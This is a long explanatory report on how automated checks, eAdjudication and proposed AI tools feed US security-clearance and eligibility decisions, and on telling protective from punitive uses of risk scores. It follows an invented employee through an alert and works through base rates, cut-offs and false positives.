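# Human oversight of algorithmic eligibility and clearance decisions: telling protective from punitive use

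## What the decisions are and what protective and punitive use mean

Governments and large employers use automated checks to help decide who may hold a security clearance, fly an aircraft, carry a weapon or keep a sensitive job. Software searches records about a person, or estimates how likely that person is to cause or suffer harm, and passes the result to an official. The official may respond to the same result by offering help or by taking the role away. Policies usually name this official as the safeguard against a wrong or unfair outcome.

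By June 2026 the United States government had enrolled 78 per cent of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Continuous vetting consists of automated record checks that repeat for as long as a person holds a clearance or position. At the end of June the government retired nearly all of the periodic reinvestigations that these checks replace.

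### One alert, three outcomes

Joan Pruitt, an invented employee, repairs radar equipment for a defence contractor and has held a Secret clearance for nine years. In March a routine credit check turns up $18,000 of new debt, part of it overdue. The same week she misses a night shift without calling in. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, lists seven categories of information that continuous vetting covers. Credit is one of them but attendance is not, so the missed shift would reach her file only if somebody at the contractor reported it.

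Suppose somebody does. Software combines the two facts into a figure of 62 out of 100 and sends an alert, as it does for anyone above 50. (The figure is as invented as Pruitt. It makes the rest easier to follow.)

In one version of what happens next, a debt counsellor calls her. The call is confidential, she can decline it, and nobody who decides on clearances learns of it. In another, the agency suspends her access for thirty days and tells her when she can return, provided she has agreed to a repayment plan by then. In the third, she permanently loses her clearance and, because her job requires one, her job.

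Officials handling a real alert have much the same range of options. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, first assesses whether an alert is valid. Its staff then either work with the person on the problem or, in some cases, suspend or revoke the clearance, as DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common standard for US clearance decisions, add two options between these. An adjudicator, the trained official who decides such cases, can recommend that Pruitt keep her clearance with a warning about future incidents. Pruitt can also keep it on condition that she accepts measures such as extra monitoring, periodic financial statements or counselling sessions.

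Under those guidelines, an adjudicator can also read her debt as a possible sign of poor self-control or bad judgment, which concerns her character, or as a possible source of pressure to raise money illegally, which concerns her situation. It counts in her favour if the causes were largely beyond her control, such as a medical emergency, a divorce or predatory lending, and she acted responsibly; if she has had counselling from a credible source and the problem is coming under control; or if she is keeping to a repayment plan. This links the first outcome awkwardly to the last, because an adjudicator can count counselling in her favour only if they know about it. If she keeps it confidential, some of her best evidence stays out of the file.

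### The terms, using Pruitt's case

A *score* is any automated assessment of a person that reaches a decision-maker. It can be a number such as Pruitt's 62, a category such as "high risk", a bare alert, or a paragraph of machine-written summary. The decision on whether she may keep her clearance is an *eligibility decision*, as are similar decisions about jobs, licences and benefits. A *reviewer* is a human who sees the score and can accept, change or reject the suggested outcome. Her case may pass through several reviewers, perhaps an analyst who checks that the debt is hers and later the adjudicator. The *cut-off* is the score above which somebody acts, here 50.

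The remaining terms concern mistakes across a group of people. Suppose the agency runs its software on 10,000 employees, 100 of whom pose the risk it is meant to detect. The *base rate*, the share of the group that poses the risk, is then 1 per cent. Suppose 400 people score above 50, and 80 of them are among the 100 who pose the risk. The other 320 are *false positives*, people wrongly flagged. The 20 people the software missed are *false negatives*. The agency could truthfully announce that its software finds 80 per cent of the people who pose the risk, even though four out of five alerts are wrong.

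Whether Pruitt is one of the 320 depends on what the agency is looking for. Her score is 62 whatever the aim, so the alert alone isn't enough to tell. If the agency wants to find employees in financial difficulty, she is a correct hit, since the debt exists and she is struggling with it. If it wants to find employees who will sell secrets, she is almost certainly a false positive.

Published figures on real systems do not supply these quantities. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Quarterly Progress Report* for the end of 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. This figure counts alerts that somebody could act on. It is not a base rate, because it does not show how many of the people concerned would have done any harm.

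### Consequence and purpose

Pruitt's three outcomes differ first in their *consequence*, meaning what happens to her. *Support* gives her something, such as a call, treatment or a service. *Exclusion* denies, suspends or removes a role, clearance, licence or benefit. Anyone with access to her file can tell which of these she got, when and for how long.

*Purpose* is harder to identify because an observer has to infer it. *Protective use* of a score aims to prevent harm, either through support or through an exclusion no wider or longer than the risk requires. *Punitive use* penalises the person, or restricts them beyond what the risk requires. These are working definitions, and courts have their own, different tests for punishment. In practice, observers rely mostly on whether a restriction exceeds the risk, because motives are hard to prove but they can compare the length of a suspension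 with the length of the problem that caused it.

Consequence and purpose vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Protective purpose | Punitive purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Support** | A debt counsellor calls Pruitt in confidence. She can decline, and the people who decide on clearances never hear of it. | Pruitt must attend counselling and hand over bank statements to keep her clearance. The demands continue after she has paid off the debt, and the counsellor reports what she says to the security office. |
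| **Exclusion** | An airline grounds a pilot for ten days while he takes a medicine that causes drowsiness. He flies again when the course ends. | An agency permanently revokes Pruitt's clearance over a debt she is already repaying, as a lesson to her colleagues. |

People tend to overlook the top right and bottom left cells because they naturally assume that help is kind and exclusion is harsh.

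The conditions that an adjudicator can attach to a clearance are a documented counterpart to compulsory help. Such a condition need not be punitive. The Security Executive Agent reserves conditions for problems that the evidence only partly resolves, and for Pruitt the alternative may well be losing the clearance. While she still owes the money, a financial statement every quarter might be the lightest measure that works. The condition becomes surveillance if it outlasts the debt, or if the counselling sessions exist mainly to produce information about her. A file that records only "counselling: attended" would not show whether this had happened.

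The short grounding protects both the passengers and the pilot, who is on the same aircraft. The US military has a close equivalent for people who work with nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), when medical care, prescribed medication or short-term stress may impair someone's performance, the responsible commander decides whether to remove that person from nuclear duties until the treatment or stress ends. The Department of the Air Force's version of the manual limits a suspension to three months at first, and the commander can extend it in three-month steps to a maximum of one year. The commander can also end it as soon as the reason for it has gone. These are good signs of a protective purpose, because the exclusion lasts only as long as the risk.

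If the reason for a suspension persists and still affects reliability, the commander must decertify the person within the year, and the decision goes on their permanent record. Reinstatement requires a written request and approval from senior officials. A suspension that began over a few weeks of stress can therefore lead to a permanent record of decertification. Whether the exclusion has gone from protective to punitive depends on whether it outlasted the risk.

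Official labels are a limited guide to whether a decision is protective or punitive. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), an earlier instruction on the same programme, stated that losing certification for nuclear duty is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action" and does not necessarily reflect badly on a person's suitability for unrelated work. This is evidence of what the department intended, but it cannot establish how a particular commander used the power or how the next employer would read the record.

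Even the person who signs an exclusion may not know its purpose. A sexual assault victim in the nuclear programme can choose to report confidentially. If the assault affects the victim's fitness for duty, a medical officer may tell the commander to suspend the victim without revealing the assault. This secrecy benefits the victim, but the commander and anyone who later audits the commander would see only a suspension.

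Some programmes are intended from the start both to care for employees and to reduce the danger they may pose. DCSA says the Defense Department's Prevention, Assistance and Response programme gives commanders options to care for their staff that could also reduce insider threats and workplace violence. In a 2020 research note, the department's Office of People Analytics (OPA) traced the programme to policies on violence prevention, insider threats and personnel vetting, and linked many of the obstacles to implementing it to these mixed origins. Care and threat reduction are often compatible, but an employee who gets a call from such a programme still has reason to wonder which one prompted it.

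### Who bears the cost of confusing them

A person can be harmed before anyone decides their case. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a complaint from LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts have delayed employees' moves into new positions or programmes. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, the number of alert cases awaiting resolution rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. If Pruitt misses a promotion while her case awaits resolution, she has been excluded, in a sense, although nobody ordered it and no adjudicator will review it.

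The institution has its own stake in helping Pruitt. It has trained her for nine years, and calling her early about her debt is cheaper than replacing her. It also depends on people reporting problems. The Air Force Materiel Command acknowledges that many people hesitate to make a report on a hunch when it might damage a career. If staff believe that every offer of help leads to the adjudicator, they have a reason to keep quiet about the problems the institution wants to catch early.

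A false negative, on the other hand, may badly hurt third parties, including the passengers on the pilot's aircraft, Pruitt's colleagues, and anyone whom a leaked secret would endanger. FedManager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* describes a clearance holder who became the subject of a fugitive warrant for attempted murder. Continuous vetting produced an alert the next day. After staff validated it, the authorities arrested the holder, who also lost the clearance. It would be absurd to call that exclusion punitive merely because it was severe, or to suggest a confidential phone call instead. A DCSA official cited the case to promote the programme, so it is presumably one of the programme's strongest examples. It is also an easy case, since the warrant was a formal accusation of a violent crime and required no prediction. A reviewer can infer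 far less from Pruitt's debt, and US policy instructs adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That rule protects third parties by accepting more false positives, which harm people in Pruitt's position.

### Three questions

How an agency should handle Pruitt's alert depends on whether protective and punitive uses need different scores or only different cut-offs on the same score. Researchers on criminal justice disagree about this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) recommends separating the statistical task of estimating risk from the policy task of choosing what to do about it. Detention is not the only alternative to release, and even where it is appropriate, someone must still choose the threshold. On that view, the agency can keep Pruitt's score of 62 but needs one cut-off for the phone call and another for revocation. *Interventions over Predictions*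 (2017) notes that most risk assessments already inform both punishment and treatment, and argues that they should be diagnostic, treating risk as something that the right intervention can lower. A diagnostic tool would have to show why Pruitt is in debt, which the agency cannot learn from a score of 62, whatever cut-off it chooses. Outside criminal justice, *Context matters* discusses predictions used to direct tutoring to struggling students or housing assistance to families near homelessness, and argues that bias may need to be measured differently where the result is extra help.

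A reviewer may not be able to tell the purposes apart. The analyst who opens Pruitt's alert sees a number and two facts. Unless the screen or the procedure shows whether the case is going to a counsellor or an adjudicator, the analyst may approve the first step of a revocation while believing it is the first step in getting Pruitt help.

The last question is what keeps protective and punitive use separate once a score exists. An adjudicator would be interested in the counsellor's notes, and nothing about the data prevents the counsellor from sharing them. Only a law, an institutional barrier or a *separation rule*, which stops information held for support from reaching those who decide on exclusion, could do that. Pruitt would want to know which of these exists and whether anyone enforces it before deciding whether to take the counsellor's call.

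## How automated checks feed a security clearance decision

Pruitt's alert concerns a clearance she already holds. Someone hired into her job today would have to get one first, and continuous vetting would be the last of eight steps. Software is used in nearly all of them, mostly to gather and sort information for people. The main exception is adjudication, where, if an applicant's records look clean, software can approve the applicant without anyone reading the file.

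| Step | What software does | What a person sees | What can end a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Very little | An employer's request and the access the job requires | The employer withdraws the request and the case lapses |
| Questionnaire | Checks for missing or faulty entries | The applicant's own answers | A deliberate lie or omission |
| Record checks | Queries police, credit, FBI and other databases | A result for each check and the record behind it | A serious record, or one the applicant hid |
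| Interim or preliminary decision | Searches the records most likely to reveal a problem | The early results | A refusal or delay, if the employer will not wait |
| Investigation | Sends inquiries and compiles the results | Interviews, replies from former employers and a report | Evidence that contradicts the questionnaire |
| Adjudication | Approves clean cases | The full file in every other case | A denial |
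| Appeal | Very little | The agency's written reasons and the applicant's reply | A denial that stands |
| Continuous vetting | Repeats the record checks and sends alerts | The alert, then whatever an analyst finds behind it | Suspension or revocation |

### From the first form to the decision

A person can apply for a clearance only if an employer sponsors them, so if they lose that job during vetting, their case usually ends too.

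For more than thirty years, applicants filled in one of the same three forms. In April 2026 DCSA began to introduce a single replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, starting with the updates that people submit every five years. DCSA had collected just over 300 of the new questionnaires by the end of June, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The form will eventually fill in some answers from existing data. That should keep people from leaving out an old address they have forgotten, but an applicant who overlooks a mistake in a pre-filled answer will have signed a form that contains it.

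Admitting past trouble seems to hurt applicants less than they might fear. Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *eAdjudication*, examined 6,331 Secret-level cases for the Defense Department. Applicants admitted using illegal drugs in 468 of these cases and having delinquent debt in 254. Adjudicators approved all of these applicants, with at most one exception.

A full investigation is slow, so agencies can make a preliminary determination from a few informative sources and let the person start work. Between April and June 2026, preliminary determinations took about 11 days for moderate-risk positions, which include jobs that need a Secret clearance, and about 24 days for high-risk positions, which include jobs that need Top Secret. Initial investigations averaged 57 and 82 days, respectively. The Council planned to automate some preliminary determinations by August. An applicant who fails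 to get one may lose the job, because an employer with an urgent need may not wait two months for the full investigation.

In April the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under new standards, which replace five levels of investigation with three. The remaining investigating agencies are due to follow by September 2027. Under the established system, the finished file contains a short code for the result of each check and one overall code for the seriousness of the case. The overall code ranges from "no issues" to "major", and much of what happens next depends on it.

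An adjudicator then applies the national guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The thirteen guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, alcohol, drug use, criminal conduct and finances. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it, such as the causes of a debt like Pruitt's, and the adjudicator weighs them in light of the person's life as a whole. An adjudicator who intends to deny a clearance sends the applicant a written statement of reasons. The applicant can reply and, if the clearance is still denied, appeal. A contractor's employee such as Pruitt can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

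### After the clearance

By the time DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations in June, agencies had almost stopped ordering them. They scheduled 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026. DCSA will finish the reinvestigations already under way and allows a few exceptions.

For somebody like Pruitt, the main change is in timing. Under the old arrangement, her debt might have gone unnoticed until her next reinvestigation, by which time she could have paid it off. Now an analyst may hear of it while it is still growing. Early notice helps her if a counsellor responds while the debt is still manageable, but if the agency suspends her instead, it takes away the months in which she might have solved the problem herself.

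Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress. Agencies enrolled more people over that period, so the rise doesn't show that the workforce has become riskier. Follow-up on alerts helped increase DCSA's unfinished background investigations from 101,000 to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026, so alerts about existing clearance holders can delay new applicants.

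Federal employees, unlike contractors, also face a separate judgment about whether they are suitable for government work. In June the Office of Personnel Management finalised a rule clarifying how agencies may raise suitability concerns throughout a person's career. An employee could therefore lose the job on suitability grounds while keeping a security clearance.

### Electronic adjudication

Since 2010, the Defense Department has used software to approve clean cases, a process it calls electronic adjudication, or eAdjudication. An executive order has authorised such automated procedures since 2008. By the department's count, an early version saved nearly $3.2 million, the salaries of about 28 full-time staff.

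*Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation* (Youpa, Baweja and colleagues, 2018) describes the process for Secret-level cases. The software first confirms that it can read the file, that the file identifies the applicant and contains only the expected kinds of check, and that its overall code is "no issues". It then compares every relevant questionnaire answer and the result of every record check with a list of acceptable values. Finally, it searches internal security files for incidents reported since the investigation began. The software grants eligibility if everything is acceptable and sends the case to a human adjudicator if even one value is not.

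These rules can approve an applicant but cannot refuse one or excuse an issue. An adjudicator may decide that a debt from a hospital bill is not a concern, but the software records only that the credit check found an issue. Pruitt's file would therefore go to a human, as she would want.

The people who wrote the rules preferred unnecessary reviews to wrong approvals, and the 2020 test by Baweja and colleagues gives an idea of how strongly. The researchers ran the software on the 6,331 Secret-level cases, whose outcomes they already knew, and then again after loosening the rules in stages.

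| | Existing rules | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software approved, adjudicator approved | 224 | 787 |
| Software referred to a human, adjudicator approved | 6,106 | 5,543 |
| Software referred to a human, outcome unfavourable | 1 | 1 |
| Software approved, outcome unfavourable | 0 | 0 |

Under the existing rules the software approved 3.5 per cent of the cases. Investigators had marked 2,084 files as free of issues, and about nine in ten of those still went to a human.

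Many of the reasons were trivial. An applicant who misremembered the month of a graduation failed because the date did not match the school's record. The software also failed boys under 18 who had not registered for possible conscription, although the law does not require registration until 18. In more than a thousand cases, the file contained a check on the citizenship or immigration status of a foreign-born spouse or relative. The rules had no provision for such a check, so its presence sent the case to a human whatever the result. Referral does not mean refusal, but it takes time, so applicants with immigrant families would have had to wait more often than others.

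The loosened rules raised the share of automatic approvals to 12.4 per cent. Correcting the mistake about conscription was harmless and added only five approvals. Other changes are harder to judge. One let a case through when the inquiry to a former employer came back undeliverable, so missing information counted in the applicant's favour. Another accepted files that investigators had coded E, for "other disqualifying issues", and this alone added 196 approvals. The researchers proposed it because E cases had failed much the same rules as cases with no issues. The label may overstate the problems usually found in these files, but that is a weak reason to approve people automatically.

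None of the changes led the software to approve someone an adjudicator had turned down, but there was only one unfavourable case in which it could have done so. Even that case was not a final denial, because the agency had sent its statement of reasons and was waiting for the applicant's reply.

One case is far too few to estimate how many risky people the rules would miss. Software that missed half of all such people would still have an even chance of catching a single one. To be 95 per cent confident that the rules miss fewer than one in twenty, the department would need about 59 unfavourable cases without a miss, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. At one unfavourable case per 6,331 files, that means testing about 370,000 files.

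Baweja and colleagues acknowledged the problem, and also that their convenience sample might not represent the department's workforce. It consisted of recently completed cases, and contested ones take longer to finish, so it may well have contained too few refusals. Their parallel test on 2,694 lower-level cases had twelve unfavourable outcomes and no wrong approvals, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because only one of those twelve people was refused. Seven received a favourable decision with counselling or a warning, and four received an access card after further review. A software fault had also forced the researchers to switch off the rules on drug use and dual citizenship.

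Running the software on old cases that ended in refusal would show whether it approves people whom adjudicators refused, without the need to test 370,000 files. Youpa and colleagues had recommended research on such cases two years earlier. They also recommended that adjudicators regularly re-examine some of the cases the software had approved, as the department had done with a random 1 per cent under an earlier version. Both would be worth doing, though they would compare the software only with adjudicators' decisions. If the software and an adjudicator both approved someone who later sold secrets, these tests would count the approval as correct.

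The 2020 percentages are too old to describe how the software performs now. By June 2026, 39 agencies were using the current service, eVetting, against a target of 68. That count doesn't measure how many applicants now get a clearance without a human reading their file. The government also wants to automate more low-risk decisions through a new computer system, which it first expected to finish in 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027.

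### A package of evidence

DCSA now has plans for AI that go well beyond fixed rules. At a conference in June 2026, Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at the agency, said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours. According to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, he described AI that would make "little tiny decisions" and then give a human a "package of evidence" for the conclusion a senior analyst would reach. He did not name the systems involved. DCSA clears companies as well as people, and he presumably had companies mainly in mind, since he mentioned some 43,000 clearance requests a year, far fewer than the roughly 2 million background investigations the agency conducts.

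DCSA (2026) set out its plans for individuals in a strategy published the same month. The agency promises adjudicators new decision-support tools and a system that routes cases by risk, and it aims to have at least ten AI pilots in regular use across the agency by March 2027. It also promises that "people will own every trust decision". Taken literally, this does not fit electronic adjudication, where no person looks at a case the software approves. DCSA may mean that people wrote the rules, or that only people can refuse an applicant. Either would be a real safeguard, but a weaker one than the wording suggests.

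When a case fails electronic adjudication, the adjudicator gets the whole file and can look up which value caused the failure. By contrast, an analyst who receives a package of evidence sees facts that software has already selected and ordered, possibly with a conclusion attached. The package may mislead even if each of those choices was reasonable.

Suppose Pruitt's debt came from a hospital bill and she has already arranged to repay it. A system might summarise her file as "$18,000 of new debt, part overdue; missed a shift without notice the same week". Another might also mention the hospital bill and the repayment plan. Both summaries are accurate, but the first omits the facts that count in her favour under the national guidelines, and an adjudicator who reads only that summary has little reason to look for them.

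The same technology could help her. A tired adjudicator with a long file may miss the hospital bill, and software that searched for mitigating facts would find it more reliably. DCSA could measure which of these happens by having experienced adjudicators read a sample of complete files and list what the packages left out, for and against the applicant. In an ordinary case, it matters whether the package links each statement to the underlying record and whether the reviewer has time to open it.

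### Screening researchers

The government has begun to apply similar methods to scientists who apply for research grants and may never need a clearance. These scientists can also be excluded, by losing a grant over suspected foreign ties.

Navy Times reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) that the Defense Department's inspector general had found two staff were responsible for checking more than 27,000 research awards. In January 2026 the department directed its AI office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring. Graham (2026) reported in October, in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, that the Transportation Department was also using AI to look for applicants' links to potential adversaries.

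When two people are responsible for 27,000 awards, some automation is hard to argue against. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants more human expertise in this work, accepts it for tedious jobs such as comparing the organisations in a financial disclosure with a blacklist. Problems arise when software has to interpret a relationship. A House committee used AI tools to help prepare a 2025 report on military funding for research with Chinese partners. According to Navy Times, the report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as American-funded because the paper referred to work that the US military had paid for. The committee declined to comment, and it is unclear whether software or staff introduced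 the errors.

People had made the same kind of mistake without AI. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He warned that AI trained on citation and affiliation data could inherit those assumptions. A human reviewer would then help only if the reviewer didn't share them.

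Researchers have little chance to catch such errors themselves. The Defense Department told Navy Times that it does not normally disclose the criteria it uses to assess threats or how it weighs them, whether a person or a machine does the assessing. One reason for secrecy is that a spy could use the criteria to avoid detection. But a scientist who doesn't know that an old co-author counts against her can't explain that they last worked together ten years ago. GAO separately reviewed five agencies that fund research and found that they had adopted safeguards against discrimination, such as several levels of review, to varying degrees.

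### AI and the polygraph

Some clearances also require a polygraph examination, in which an examiner asks questions while instruments record the person's physical reactions. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences judged the method too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees (Congressional Research Service, 2007), and the inaccuracy is a bigger problem when almost everyone tested is innocent. Agencies still use polygraphs, and according to a commentary in Defense One (2025), they have halted clearances after an examiner noted strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when no one later documented any disqualifying conduct.

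In autumn 2026 a dispute arose over how much AI the Defense Department intends to add to clearance checks. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported that declassified slides and earlier official statements described tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Sternstein also reported that the department was still preparing the tools in July. Critics, including national security lawyers and scientists, objected that such analysis lacks scientific support and would compound existing errors.

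DCSA replied that its current research on modernising the polygraph involves no generative AI or large language models, and no analysis of voices, facial expressions or micro-expressions. It added that it would keep watching such technologies in case they became useful. It did not mention the other AI models in the slides, which scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech". The Pentagon therefore seems to have given up on analysing voices and faces, at least for now, but it is unclear whether it has also given up on analysing language.

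Another possible check would use eye movements and changes in pupil size. DCSA has funded research on whether these can reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The polygraph is a low standard, given what the National Academy concluded about it.

A deception score would also be unusually hard to contest. Pruitt can answer an alert about her debt with a bank statement, but if software rates her account of a foreign holiday as deceptive, she may have no document that could disprove the rating. An adjudicator could check the score only against another impression of her honesty.

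### What the overseers can see

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the clearance process and has required agencies to send it figures every quarter since 2019. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) assessed 305 of these figures from seven agencies that together report on over 90 per cent of people with clearances. It found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, which together make up 63 per cent of those assessed. About half of the inaccurate figures were off by at least 50 per cent.

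ODNI pays most attention to speed, and the speed figures were among the least accurate, with 36 of 42 wrong. Most of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA. Agencies were supposed to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and average the rest. DCSA also left out the slowest cases at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the first stage appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36. The mistake began in fiscal year 2020, and DCSA corrected it for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

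GAO could check the totals only against the agencies' own case records, and it could not check whether those records were true. If an agency had carried out 25 investigations but recorded only 10, GAO would have counted a reported total of 10 as accurate. The data could therefore be less accurate than the 63 per cent figure suggests.

Besides the totals, ODNI has inspection teams that visit about 30 agencies or parts of agencies a year to read case files and interview staff. A careful inspector might well notice that one office suspends people for longer than their problems last. But more than 100 agencies take part in the process, and ODNI told GAO it lacks both the infrastructure and the expertise to conduct audits. Officials also said they use the quarterly data to measure progress only on timeliness.

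GAO examined two of the figures that ODNI collects on continuous vetting: the average time an agency takes to validate an alert, and the average time it then takes to remove the person's access. Even if they were calculated better, these figures would not show whether agencies use alerts to protect or to punish, because neither covers how long the person stayed excluded or whether anybody offered help first. An agency could keep a hundred people in Pruitt's position suspended long after they had repaid their debts, and both figures would look good as long as it had suspended them promptly.

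## Why help and exclusion call for different cut-offs and error tests

When Joan Pruitt's alert arrives, the agency knows at best how often people with alerts like hers turn out to have a serious problem, not whether she has one. How high that rate must be to justify acting depends on the action. If the agency is wrong about her, a phone call wastes ten minutes of her time, but she could lose the job because of a suspension.

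### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that a person has the problem. Let B be the good that acting does if they have it, and C the harm that acting does if they don't, both compared with doing nothing and in the same units. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C. The agency should therefore act when

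**p > C / (B + C)**

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, the agency needs to be more than 50 per cent sure before it acts. If the good is nine times the harm, 10 per cent is enough. Better software can give a more informative estimate of the probability that acting is correct, but how high that probability has to be depends only on the size of the good and the harm.

Suppose that 100 of an agency's 10,000 staff have a serious problem. The agency's score flags 80 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900, so 13.9 per cent of the 575 people flagged are true cases. These numbers are invented, and this score is a little less accurate than the one at Pruitt's agency. Suppose also that reaching a true case does 50 units of good, whether through a support call or a suspension, while a needless call does 1 unit of harm and a needless suspension does 25.

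| | Support call | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Good per true case (B) | 50 | 50 |
| Harm per false positive (C) | 1 | 25 |
| Act if the chance exceeds | 2% | 33% |
| Good from 80 true cases | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm from 495 false positives | 495 | 12,375 |
| Net result | +3,505 | −8,375 |

So the agency should call all 575 people, but suspending them all would do far more harm than good.

The 13.9 per cent is an average, and people with the highest scores are probably more likely than that to have a problem. If 24 of the 40 highest scorers were true cases, the chance among them would be 60 per cent, and suspending those 40 would produce a net gain of 800. This is the argument for keeping one score and giving it two cut-offs. To set them, the agency has to check how many people with scores near a given level had the problem. Without that check, it can't treat Pruitt's score of 62 out of 100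 as a 62 per cent chance.

Doing better than nothing is also a low bar for a suspension. The table gives both actions the same B, so the call is the better choice at every level of risk, including among the top 40. For suspension to be the better choice, it would have to do about four times as much good in a true case as a call for the whole flagged group (199 against 50), and about a third more for the top 40 (66 against 50). An agency that wants its exclusions to go no further than the risk requires should compare suspension with the lighter measure in this way. The calculations also assume that the score finds 80 of the 100 people whichever consequence follows, which will be wrong if staff who fear suspension hide their problems.

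### Choosing B and C

B and C are value judgements. No measurement can establish how many wrongly suspended technicians are worth one prevented breach. In a suspension, Pruitt bears most of C, while much of B goes to other people.

A security official could reasonably choose a much larger B. If suspending a true case prevented a catastrophic leak and B were 1,000, the cut-off for suspension would fall to 2.4 per cent. Suspending all 575 people would then have a net benefit of 67,625, despite the 495 mistakes.

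But the 1,000 and the 13.9 per cent must refer to the same problem. Suppose the 100 true cases are people with serious debts, and only one of them would ever sell a secret. The chance that a flagged person is that one is about 0.14 per cent, far below 2.4 per cent. Combining the base rate of debt with the value of stopping a spy is an easy mistake, and it would make almost any suspension look justified.

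An agency that never writes down B and C still chooses a ratio between them. If it suspends everyone flagged in this example, it acts as though catching each true case mattered more than avoiding six wrongful suspensions. Its officials may believe that, but they should be willing to state that judgment openly.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind for security screening is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the report behind the National Academy of Sciences' verdict on polygraphs. In its example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, all take a test with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council considered this accuracy higher than a real polygraph could achieve in screening.

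| | Sensitive cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict cut-off, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly and misses eight of the ten spies. The sensitive cut-off catches six more spies, but 1,559 more loyal employees fail, or about 260 for each extra spy caught.

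The decision rule justifies dismissing everyone who fails at the sensitive cut-off only if catching a spy is worth ending about 200 loyal careers. Some people would accept that if the spy could do enough damage. However, losing 1,598 loyal employees would also weaken national security, so C is larger than the harm to the employees themselves.

The base rate matters more here than the quality of the test. The National Research Council applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. A detective could therefore reasonably trust a test that would be nearly useless for screening staff.

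Passing the test is also weak evidence of innocence. At the strict cut-off, an employee's chance of being a spy falls from 10 in 10,000 before the test to about 8 in 10,000 after passing it. Yet the Council found that many officials believed passing clears a person of suspicion.

The Council advised that agencies, if they use polygraph screening at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against the employee. This lowers C. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in the same way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, whereas agencies have no such test to follow the polygraph. Further investigation can also drag on, as it does for unresolved continuous vetting alerts. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers in "practical suspension", sometimes for years. An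 agency may therefore set a low cut-off because it expects a quick check that ends up taking months.

The Council thought the right cut-off would vary with the job. Turning away an applicant usually does less harm than losing a trained employee, and a rejected nuclear physicist loses more than a rejected baggage screener. Where a mistake does little harm, or a missed spy could do great damage, it makes sense to use a cut-off that flags more people. But the Council declined to put numbers on these harms. It judged the evidence too weak and saw no scientific way to measure staff morale and the chance of catching a spy on one scale. It wanted elected officials or their designees to make the choice. This is a fair objection to treating 50 and 25 as measurements, but the rule is still useful for showing which values a proposed cut-off assumes, so that officials can debate them.

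The Energy Department later reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of loyal employees who fail, but someone who fails is more likely to be a spy only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

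### Which mistakes to compare between groups

A cut-off that suits the workforce as a whole may still make most of its mistakes about one group of workers. In 2018 a University of Chicago team released a free toolkit for checking this. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) reports that early users complained that the toolkit offered too many measures of fairness and no guidance on choosing among them. The team responded with a decision tree for choosing a measure based on whether the planned action will help or hurt people.

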